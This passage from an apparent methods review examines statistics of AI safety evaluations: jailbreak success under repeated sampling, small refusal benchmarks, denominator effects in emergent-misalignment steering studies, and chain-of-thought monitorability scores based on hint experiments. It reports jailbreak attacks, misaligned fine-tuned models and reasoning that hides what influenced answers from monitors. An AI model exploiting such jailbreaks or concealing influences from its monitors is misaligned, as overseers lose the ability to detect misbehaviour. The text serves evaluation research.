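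Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with more repeats. They sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness. Their language-model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check gave about 42%. With one response per request, the same judge had found no successes. These results are compatible. If every response had a 0.7% chance of success, about half the requests would succeed at least once in 100 tries, but a single pass through all 50 requests would still have a 71% chance of no successes. Extra attempts also give an imperfect judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success, which may account for part of the increase.

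Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking in Nguyen and colleagues' study. On Vicuna-7B, the DeepInception attack scored 32% with one response per goal, and the rewriting attack scored 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. Both gaps are more than three standard errors wide if the 50 goals count as independent samples, so the choice of goals is unlikely to explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once. They also cut both the number of responses and the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

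Replications can change the counting rule while keeping the prompts and model the same, which is not possible with published totals alone. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the available logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the original results. The models in these replications are small and several years old, so the percentages do not apply to current frontier models, although the effect of extra attempts applies to any model that sometimes gives a different answer to the same request.

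### Ten prompts per category

Chu and colleagues used 160 prompts, 10 for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Each prompt therefore accounts for 10 percentage points of a category's refusal rate. If a model refuses all ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from 0 to 31%.

Other benchmarks have categories of a similar size. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) combines several test sets, including SORRY-Bench (440 prompts in 44 categories) and BeaverTails-Eval (700 prompts in 14 categories). *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses five prompts in each of 18 categories.

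| Prompts in the category | Example | Effect of one prompt on the rate | Upper limit of the 95% interval after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Broadwater | 20 points | 52% |
| 10 | Chu and colleagues; SORRY-Bench (average) | 10 points | 31% |
| 50 | BeaverTails-Eval (average) | 2 points | 7% |

Small categories can also differ in rank by chance. Suppose a model fails on 10% of harmful prompts in each of 16 categories. With ten prompts per category, an average of between five and six categories would show no failures, and at least one would show a failure rate of 30% or more 69% of the time. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was safe in some areas and weak in another.

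Repeated sampling makes it easier to detect failures on the chosen prompts. Broadwater first sampled three responses per prompt, then 100 per prompt using the same prompts and models. Several categories that showed no failures at three responses per prompt showed some at 100. But 500 responses to five prompts still cover only five ways of asking for something harmful, so they provide little evidence of how the model would respond to other prompts.

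Even the count of ten can be too high if some of the prompts are harmless. Chu and colleagues reported that plain prompts succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues suspected a problem with the prompts and compared the ten in the Political Activities category with the OpenAI usage policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that compliance would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many prompts asked whether the model could do something, without giving it enough detail to do it.

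Chu and colleagues concluded that this category was especially vulnerable, with an ASR above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading. They also note that nobody had matched prompt difficulty across categories, so differences in ASR between categories could reflect the prompts used, even if every prompt was harmful.

In the audit's sample answers, Llama 3 refused only one of the ten prompts, the one clear violation. Its refusal rate was 10% for the category as published, but 100% if only the clear violation is counted as valid. With one valid prompt, the exact 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the category provides almost no information about whether Llama 3 refuses this kind of request.

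The audit classifies every prompt in only one category, though it also gives examples of harmless prompts from another, Adult Content. It therefore doesn't show that 90% of the prompts in the other categories are invalid too. The classifications are the researchers' own reading of a policy, and most of the prompts were borderline.

Errors in an automatic filter for harmful prompts also affect which prompts are in the denominator of every refusal rate later computed on the filtered set. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* used GPT-4o to sort prompts into innocuous, dual-use and harmful ones, then drew 500 from the harmful group. A manual check of 100 prompts agreed with the automatic labels 78% of the time.

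Prompts can also be harmful but too easy. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, about 3,180 of the 6,000 prompts (53%) were labeled malicious. Even if all 509 prompts that made a model fail were among them, at least 84% of the malicious prompts produced no harmful response from any of the seven models. These prompts enlarge the denominator but don't help distinguish the models. Removing them would make the test more sensitive, but its failure rate would then be measured on prompts chosen because they had caused failures.

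### A 75% reduction based on five failures

As models improve, developers often compare two low failure rates. Suppose that an older model fails on 4 of 1,000 harmful prompts and a newer one on 1 of 1,000. The newer model has 75% fewer failures, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.25. The usual approximation for the variance of the ratio's logarithm is

1/4 − 1/1,000 + 1/1 − 1/1,000 ≈ 1.25,

so the standard error is about 1.12. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.25 and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.028 to 2.23. The true change could be anything from 97% fewer failures to more than twice as many.

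This interval depends almost entirely on the number of failures, and there were only five in total. If each model had been tested on a million prompts and the failures were still four and one, the interval would be practically identical. If the two models were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either, and a split of 4 to 1 or more uneven would occur about 37% of the time. One more failure by the newer model would have changed the headline from 75% fewer failures to 50% fewer.

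The absolute difference is easier to interpret. The newer model's rate is 0.3 percentage points lower, and Newcombe's method, which suits small counts, gives an interval from 0.9 points lower to 0.2 points higher. These results rule out a large increase in the failure rate but do not show that it fell. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 0.4% to 0.1% would need about 4,300 prompts per model.

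Having few events is a different problem from having few eligible cases. In this example, all 1,000 prompts are eligible, so the test measures each model's failure rate to within about a percentage point, and the developer can report both absolute rates with their intervals. In the earlier disclosure example, only four cheating runs were eligible, too few to rule out almost any disclosure rate, so the developer had no precise rate to report.

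A relative reduction divides by the older model's failure rate, which comes from four failures. The newer model had one failure, so what the reduction shows about the models' relative safety depends entirely on how five failures split between them. Those five failures are in effect the eligible cases, so the problem of few events becomes one of few eligible cases.

The definition of a failure can also greatly change a relative comparison when one model's rate is low. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses each from Gemma 3N and GPT-OSS-20B and counted failures three ways.

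| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful responses and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma had the higher failure rate under every definition, but the ratio between the two models' rates ranged from 2.5 to 11.4. The gap also changed with the definition, from 4 to 18 to 12 percentage points. Sampling error adds further uncertainty because the 9,000 responses came from only 90 prompts.

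### How much a clean result proves

Kaur calculates how far a test with no harmful responses should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is therefore 0.77, so an evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%.

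The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. A model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times, so a clean result from it would be surprising.

Kaur uses this calculation to find a boundary harm rate, below which a clean test of a given size cannot provide a chosen amount of evidence. If τ is the required likelihood ratio and r is the lower harm rate divided by the higher one, the boundary for n prompts is approximately

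p = −ln τ / (n(1 − r)).

If a test must halve the odds of the higher rate against an alternative half as high, τ and r are both 0.5. The boundary is then about 0.27% for 520 prompts and 0.0014% for 100,000, which Kaur treats as the largest feasible test. A rare but catastrophic harm could occur at a rate below even 0.0014%. In that case, Kaur argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a larger benchmark.

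The required likelihood ratio depends on how serious a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule sets τ at 0.01. A clean test then needs 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, about 9,200 for 0.1% and about 92,000 for 0.01%.

Kaur also compares a result of no failures with a result of one failure. For 520 prompts, one failure is stronger evidence than none when the higher harm rate is below about 0.13%, and weaker evidence above that. This compares only the strength of the evidence, not which rate it favours. If the higher rate is 1%, one failure still favours the lower rate, as no failures would, because about five failures would be expected at the higher rate.

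Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites by size, calculating each suite's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). It was 19% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 23% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The suites did better at ruling out a common harm in a single model. By the rule of three, a test can rule out a harm rate of 1% if the model gives no harmful responses to about 300 prompts, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and argues that developers should state which harm rates their tests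 can rule out.

These figures are calculated from each suite's size and an assumed harm rate, so they do not show how well any suite performed. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for over-refusal, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculations assume independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain variations on the same template, which makes a clean result more likely at any harm rate. A clean result is evidence about harm in deployment only if the test prompts resemble what users send.

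A more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by this team has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is stronger evidence than a clean run on 400 prompts at a harm rate of 1%. If the team still succeeded against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.67. An ASR measured only on unsafe models is therefore not enough to calculate how strong the evidence from a failed attack is. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in a campaign as a separate trial, because the attackers choose each prompt in response to the last.

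### Small datasets and large effects

Small datasets make comparisons unreliable even when failures are common. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts and that some papers test as few as 40 of them. In its example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the 95% interval for its success rate is 42% to 58%.

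Beyer and colleagues checked the statistical significance of results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, which reported that the model o1 improved on existing models in both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published chart. On XSTest, o1 answered 232 of 250 harmless prompts and Claude answered 222. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good models, was about 0.12. On StrongREJECT, an automated judge rated 274 of 313 responses from o1 as safe and 247 from Claude, with a p-value of about 0.004. Human labellers rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's as safe, with a p-value of 0.38.

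The public datasets therefore did not establish either improvement, although Beyer and colleagues accept the paper's overall finding because it also used larger internal datasets. Their tests treated the two models' results as separate samples, but both models had answered the same prompts. A paired test, which uses only the prompts where the models' results differ, might have detected a smaller improvement, but it requires the result for each prompt, and the chart gives only totals.

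The same kind of noise affects one of their own examples. They ran several versions of an attack, with small differences in implementation, on 100 prompts. ASR ranged from 71% to 85% across the five versions that included a system prompt. The reference version scored 77%. If the results are independent samples, the eight-point gap between the reference and the highest score has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance could explain it.

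Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small datasets. Some attacks require hundreds of thousands of model queries per prompt, so many academic groups might be unable to do this research with larger datasets. A small test can detect a large effect, and they cite a study that needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to a particular model had very high success rates. In another study they cite, 100 well-chosen questions were enough to closely estimate models' scores on a general-knowledge test of more than 15,000 questions.

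*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether agents that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid harmful actions, had about 252 cases per model and condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points. Sixteen of its 18 planned comparisons were significant after a correction for multiple testing. Because the 252 cases included three runs of each scenario, the researchers repeated the analysis with one run of each, or about 84 cases. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons remained significant, all but the three with the smallest effects.

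## Intervention experiments in which the treatment changes who is counted

An intervention experiment compares a model's behaviour with and without a treatment, such as fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) or steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations). Both conditions usually get the same prompts, but many studies filter the responses before scoring them, and the treatment can change which responses pass. The denominator of each rate counts only the responses that pass, so the two rates can describe different sets of cases. Assigning the treatment at random does not prevent this, because the filtering happens afterwards.

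Suppose a model gives 10 misaligned answers and 90 harmless ones to 100 prompts. Steering turns 50 of the harmless answers into gibberish and leaves the other 50 answers unchanged.

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless answers | 90 | 40 |
| Incoherent answers | 0 | 50 |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 10% | 20% |
| Misaligned share of all answers | 10% | 10% |
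| Misaligned share for the 50 prompts with coherent answers in both conditions | 20% | 20% |

The conditional rate doubled because the share of answers that pass the gate halved while the joint rate stayed the same. No answer changed from harmless to misaligned. If steering had instead garbled the ten misaligned answers, the conditional rate would have dropped to zero, and steering would have appeared to eliminate misalignment.

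The last row compares the two conditions on a common set of prompts and correctly shows no change. But the 20% rate applies only to prompts whose answers were still counted under steering, and is twice the model's original rate.

### Coherence gates in studies of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in a model fine-tuned to write insecure code that also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) uses variations on the eight open-ended questions from that work, including one about how to make a quick buck.

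In the usual scoring method, a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. Only answers that score above 50 for coherence are counted, and the misalignment rate is the share of these that are misaligned, meaning they score below 30 for alignment. The coherence cutoff is useful because fine-tuning can damage a model's language, and a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score even though it expresses no harmful view.

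Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether harmless training data could also cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences and sampled 150 answers to each of eight questions. Of the 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent and 54 were misaligned. The misaligned answers made up 5.9% of the coherent answers and 4.5% of all answers.

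A second model, fine-tuned on 200 harmless examples with a scatological theme, gave 1,039 coherent answers. Of these, 47 were misaligned, which is 4.5% of the coherent answers and 3.9% of all answers. The first model's misalignment rate is 30% higher than the second's among coherent answers but only 15% higher among all answers. The gap is wider among coherent answers because the first model gave fewer of them. Neither gap is statistically significant, even if all the answers are independent.

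In this experiment, the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of denominator. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the first model's answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Steering until few answers are coherent

Reporting the joint rate would solve the problem in the made-up example, but a joint rate can also mislead. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without fine-tuning it first. Nadaf found the steering direction by comparing the model's activations as it read identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. At each dose, or strength of steering, the model gave 700 answers to 83 questions.

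| Dose | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers (average over questions) | Mean alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 5.6% | 79.9 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 19.8% | 61.5 |
| 0.30 | 98.1% | 45.4% | 38.8 |
| 0.50 | 4.7% | 5.4% | 7.0 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 28.6 |

The misalignment rates in this table work out as shares of all answers, coherent or not, so they are joint rates. The joint rate fell from 45% to 5% between doses 0.30 and 0.50, but this is not good evidence that stronger steering made the model safer. Only 33 of the 700 answers at the higher dose were coherent, and the mean alignment score was the lowest at any dose.

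Dividing 5.4% by 4.7% would put the misaligned share of coherent answers above 100%, which is impossible. The division fails because the misalignment rate weights each question equally, while the coherence rate weights each answer equally, and the study sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions but only four to each of the other 75. The only counts that fit both published percentages are 28 misaligned answers among the 33 coherent ones, or 85%.

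The joint rate correctly describes how often a user would receive a coherent, misaligned answer, but it cannot show whether steering made the model better behaved or destroyed its ability to write, so readers also need the share of coherent answers. A random vector of the same size left 87% of answers coherent at dose 0.50 and none at 0.75, so at the highest doses the loss of coherence is not specific to the reckless direction. Nadaf estimated how misalignment grows with dose using only doses up to 0.30, a limit set before the experiment. Nadaf also warns against comparing the higher doses with the lower ones.

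Coherence data can also support a finding. In another experiment, Nadaf removed the reckless-versus-cautious component from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero while the mean coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so a loss of coherent answers cannot explain the fall.

The treatment also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The number of responses used to measure this behaviour ranged from 824 for the untreated model to 5 for one of the treated models. For those five, the published rate is 0% with an interval from 0 to 0, but an exact interval would extend to 52%. Nadaf acknowledges that two of the denominators are too small for a usable interval.

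### Freezing the denominator before the intervention

A frozen denominator is a set of eligible cases that researchers fix before the intervention and reuse in every condition. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found that freezing the denominator changed one of their results by a factor of four. They studied whether a model follows evidence in its prompt when that evidence contradicts what it learned in training. The experiment has the same structure as many safety evaluations, although following the prompt is not harmful in itself.

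The model first answers questions from memory, and the ones it gets right form the "known set". It then answers the known-set questions again after reading a passage that supports a different answer. The usual score, the update rate, is the number of answers that follow the passage divided by the number that clearly follow either the passage or memory.

Steering can affect this denominator in two ways. If the researchers steer the model during the memory test, the known set depends on the dose. Even with a fixed known set, steering can make the model give more undecided answers, which the update rate leaves out.

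Gupta and Gupta took models trained to follow the passage and steered them away from doing so. The control was a random direction of the same size. For one effect, the change was −0.040 when they counted only decided answers and −0.162 when they divided by every question in a known set fixed without steering. The second value matches their result for a model with 3 billion parameters, which followed the passage on 49.3% of 142 questions with the steering direction and 65.5% with the random one. Dividing by the fixed set also removed a false bump from the curve relating dose to behaviour.

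The distortion was smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where 41% of answers were undecided with the steering direction and 27% with the random one. The published shares imply that the update rate would have fallen by about 24 percentage points, compared with 28 points for the rate over the frozen set.

Freezing the denominator also changes what the rate means, because an undecided answer now counts as a failure to follow the passage. In the smaller model, about half of the 28-point fall comes from extra undecided answers and the rest from a return to the remembered answer. Gupta and Gupta recommend publishing the undecided share alongside the frozen rate.

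Some measures of an intervention's success have a denominator that the intervention determines. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied steering that corrects an AI agent's choice between calling a tool, asking for information, answering directly and declining. One of their measures is the share of decisions that became correct among the wrong decisions that the intervention changed.

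On Qwen3-8B, steering changed 52 wrong decisions and corrected 38 of them (73%). A simpler method that adjusts the model's output scores changed 58 and corrected 37 (64%). Of the same 87 initial errors, steering corrected 43.7% and the simpler method 42.5%. The gap between 73% and 64% arises mostly because the simpler method moved seven more decisions from one wrong action to another. Those moves could matter if some wrong actions are worse than others, but the gap is weak evidence about how many errors each method fixes.

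### Damage among the cases that steering affects

Steering can also break decisions that were already correct. In Li and Li's system, a classifier called the router reads the model's activations and triggers steering when it detects a likely error. A correct decision is "exposed" if the router triggers steering on it.

On Phi-3.5-mini, steering broke 52 of 264 correct decisions, or 20%. Only 93 of the 264 were exposed to steering, so the exposure-conditional loss, the share of exposed correct decisions that steering broke, was 56%. Steering also corrected 107 errors, and the net gain of 55 correct decisions hides the 52 it broke. The 56% is more useful for predicting losses in a deployment where the router triggers more often, provided that the exposed decisions there are similar.

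On Qwen3-8B, steering broke none of the 211 correct decisions, but only six of them were exposed. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss rate is therefore 39.3% among exposed correct decisions, compared with 1.4% among all 211. Li and Li had decided in advance to judge damage by the rate among all correct decisions, and Qwen3-8B passed. They state that this result does not establish safety for exposed decisions.

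The router decides before steering begins whether to trigger, so these six cases are already a frozen set. Freezing the set makes the comparison fair but does not add cases. A more selective router would expose fewer correct decisions to steering and loosen the bound. Bringing the bound below 5% would require 59 exposed decisions with no failures, or about 2,100 correct decisions tested at the same rate of exposure.

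### A benchmark where common items made little difference

Freezing or matching the eligible cases does not always change the conclusion. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, with about 400 test items for each.

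Their benchmark has a coherence gate and, for some behaviours, a refusal gate. Refusals to produce dangerous content are good outcomes and stay in the denominator. For hallucination and sycophancy, the benchmark excludes refusals because they contain no claim to check. A fine-tuned model that started refusing the questions it used to get wrong would have a lower hallucination rate without answering any question better.

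Fine-tuning reduced the share of coherent responses by an average of 27 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 23 points for Ministral-3-14B, enough to distort a comparison. Domingues and colleagues therefore recalculated every effect using only the items that had a score both before and after fine-tuning. The new effects correlated at 1.00 with the originals across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour. Changing the thresholds for coherence and misalignment moved none of the eight models by more than one place in the ranking.

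This is good evidence that a mismatch between the two sets of items did not create the benchmark's overall pattern. It is weaker evidence about the size of each effect, because the correlation would also be 1.00 if the mismatch had inflated every effect by the same proportion. The check also covers only items that still had a score after fine-tuning, so it does not show how the model would have behaved on the others. Domingues and colleagues warn that a large drop in coherence leaves a smaller and possibly skewed set of responses.

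The contrast with Gupta and Gupta's fourfold correction probably arises because the two studies compared different things. The benchmark's effects range from about zero to nearly the maximum, so errors of a few points would hardly affect a correlation across hundreds of effects. The same errors would matter much more for a single effect of 4 or 16 points.

### Collapse after a safe first answer

A model's own earlier behaviour can also determine which conversations are counted. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) gave eight models 500 medical conversations, each with three user messages fixed in advance. In the first message, the user describes a serious condition, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. The other two messages ask for similar information in different ways. The collapse rate is the share of conversations with a safe first answer in which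 the model later gives unsafe guidance.

The number of eligible conversations ranged from 219 for Llama 4 Maverick to 418 for Grok 4.3. The published figures also give the joint rate, the share of all 500 conversations that began safely and then collapsed.

| Model | Safe first answers | Collapse rate | Safe first answer and later collapse, share of all 500 | Any unsafe answer, share of all 500 |
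|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 418 | 24.4% | 20.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 417 | 38.8% | 32.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 398 | 48.5% | 38.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 396 | 67.4% | 53.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 327 | 70.9% | 46.4% | 80.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 219 | 79.5% | 34.8% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 371 | 81.9% | 60.8% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 369 | 96.2% | 71.0% | 97.2% |

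Llama 4 Maverick has a lower joint rate than Claude Opus 4.6, but only because 55% of its first answers were already unsafe, so those conversations could not collapse. Llama is far worse when measured by the share of conversations with any unsafe answer, which has a fixed denominator and includes failures at every stage. But only the collapse rate measures whether a model that starts out safe stays safe.

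When Jamil and Schmitt ranked the models by unsafe first answers and by collapse rate, 4 of the 28 pairs changed order. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave fewer unsafe first answers than GPT-5.4 Mini but collapsed more often. Some changes are reasonable because the two rates measure different abilities, but the collapse rates also come from different conversations. The 219 conversations that Llama began safely may be the ones in which the danger was most obvious. If so, Llama's collapse rate on the 418 that Grok began safely could be even higher than 79.5%.

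Jamil and Schmitt suggest giving every model the same safe first answer, so that all 500 conversations are eligible for every model. The test would then measure how a model continues from a safe answer it did not write, which may differ from how it continues from its own.

### When a frozen set is impossible

Researchers can freeze the set of cases only if they know which cases are eligible before the treatment begins. This is possible for a list of prompts, questions the untreated model answers correctly, and decisions it has already made, but not when eligibility depends on what the treated model does. In the disclosure example, an evaluator can give the older and newer models the same tasks but cannot choose the cheating runs in advance, and there may be no task on which both models cheat.

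Random sampling causes a similar problem. When a model writes a new answer each time, an answer given without steering has no exact counterpart with steering. Researchers can still use the same prompts in both conditions and compare how often each prompt produces a coherent or misaligned answer.

A common set can also be too small to use. Domingues and colleagues remove test items that overlap with a fine-tuning dataset's subject, so the remaining items differ between datasets. Only 23 of 400 items for hallucination, 16 of 400 for sycophancy and 1 of 400 for risks from chemical, biological and similar weapons remained across all the relevant datasets. The researchers had to drop these three behaviours from their comparison on common items. On the other five, the ranking of models correlated at 0.905 with the original ranking.

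Even a large frozen set can miss the behaviour of interest. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they told the model in a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, the rate for the same questions was 25%. Freezing the standard questions without that prompt would have made comparisons between models consistent but hidden most of the misalignment.

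When researchers cannot fix the set of eligible cases, they can still publish the share of cases that pass the gate, the conditional rate and the joint rate, and calculate how much the excluded cases could change the result. In Gupta and colleagues' first model, 282 of the 1,200 answers were incoherent. The misalignment rate over all 1,200 would be 4.5% if none of those 282 would have been misaligned had the model stayed coherent, and 28% if all of them would have been. For Nadaf's model at dose 0.50, the same calculation gives a range from 4% to 99%, so researchers can infer almost nothing from the coherent answers about how the model would have answered had it stayed coherent throughout.

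## Intervention experiments that divide by an estimated effect: monitorability scores

A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, but that works only if the text reveals what influenced the model. Researchers often test this with a hint experiment. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular option. When the answer changes to the hinted option, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

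Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. An answer counted as influenced if it matched the hint and differed from the model's answer without the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint, so its denominator depends on how easily the hints sway the model.

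The average share of answers that the hints changed ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. One model's faithfulness rate can therefore be based on more than twice as many eligible cases as another's, although even the smaller denominator is several hundred answers.

The counts are much smaller for some individual hints. One hint tells the model that it chose the hinted option in an earlier conversation. It influenced 650 answers across the 12 models, an average of 54 per model. Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged this hint 13.9% of the time, and if that rate came from 54 cases, its 95% interval would run from about 7% to 26%. Another hint moved the target answer to position A. It influenced only 186 answers, about 16 per model, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints.

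### Answers that would have changed anyway

A model's answer can also change by chance. The 186 answers are 3.1% of the 5,976 that the models gave with that hint. If a model changed its answer on 9% of repeat runs and chose evenly among the other three options, it would pick the hinted one on 3% of runs even if the hint had no effect. Chance matters much less for the strongest hint, which was presented as coming from a stolen answer key and changed 54% of answers.

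Young set the models' sampling randomness to zero. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue that this does not solve the problem, because any change to the prompt can alter a few words early in the reasoning and thereby change the rest, even if the model treats the added text as irrelevant. They conclude that this kind of experiment can show only how much a hint shifts the distribution of answers, not whether it influenced an individual response. Measuring that shift requires many samples with and without the hint, and the denominator becomes an estimated effect instead of a count.

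### How OpenAI's score works

Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a score on this idea in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025. The score measures whether a monitor can work out what influenced the model, which doesn't require a complete account of the model's reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, an April 2026 follow-up by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. Its chain of thought is incomplete, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it.

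The score starts from the total effect, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of responses that give the hinted answer with and without the hint, this effect is

TE = p₁ − p₀.

The minimum share of hinted answers that the hint caused is

R = TE / p₁.

Epidemiologists call this quantity the excess fraction. If f is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present, the true-positive rate is

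TPR = min(1, f / R).

A monitor therefore gets full marks if it flags at least as many answers as the hint must have caused. The final score also takes false alarms into account:

g-mean² = TPR × √(TNR₀ × TNR₁).

TNR₀ is the share of responses the monitor leaves unflagged when the hint was absent. TNR₁ is the same share when the hint was present but the model gave another answer. The formula keeps the two rates separate because, as *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) explains, a monitor could otherwise get a good score from the easy responses without a hint while failing on the harder ones.

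Other papers use different versions of the score, so published values are not always comparable, even when the papers cite the same source. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes g-mean² as the product of the true-positive and true-negative rates, and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* uses min(1, f / R) alone.

The December 2025 paper uses g-mean² instead of the F1 score because F1 depends on the base rate. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of real cases and flags 5% of harmless ones. Its F1 score is 0.86 if half of all cases are real and 0.24 if 1% are, but its g-mean² is 0.76 either way. This makes g-mean² better suited to comparing models that misbehave at different rates, though it is still noisy when real cases are rare.

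R is only a lower bound on the share of hinted answers that the hint caused. Bürger and colleagues describe a model that makes the right diagnosis every time it sees a certain laboratory value and half the time when it doesn't. R is 0.5, but the model may have relied on the value in every case where it saw it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore uses both a lower and an upper bound. If p₁ is 0.50 and p₀ is 0.40, the hint caused at least 20% of the hinted answers and possibly all of them.

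The lower bound also makes the test easier as the effect shrinks. At R = 0.2, a monitor that flags 20% of all responses at random has a TPR of 1 and true-negative rates of 0.8, so its g-mean² is 0.8. At R = 0.8, the best random monitor scores about 0.31. A high score on a weak hint is therefore poor evidence that the monitor's flags depended on the content of the responses.

### One question with 30 samples in each condition

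OpenAI sampled 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it for each problem. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 15 of 30 responses with the hint and 12 of 30 without it. Then p₁ = 0.50, p₀ = 0.40, TE = 0.10 and R = 0.20. The standard error of TE is

√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 30) ≈ 0.13,

which is larger than the effect itself.

Suppose also that the monitor flags 2 of the 15 hinted answers. The TPR is then 0.133 / 0.20, or 0.67. Because both conditions have 30 samples, dividing the 2 flagged answers by the 3 extra hinted answers gives the same result. In the next table, only the number of hinted answers in the condition without the hint changes.

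| Hinted answers without the hint | TE | R | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 11 of 30 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 12 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 13 of 30 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 14 of 30 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
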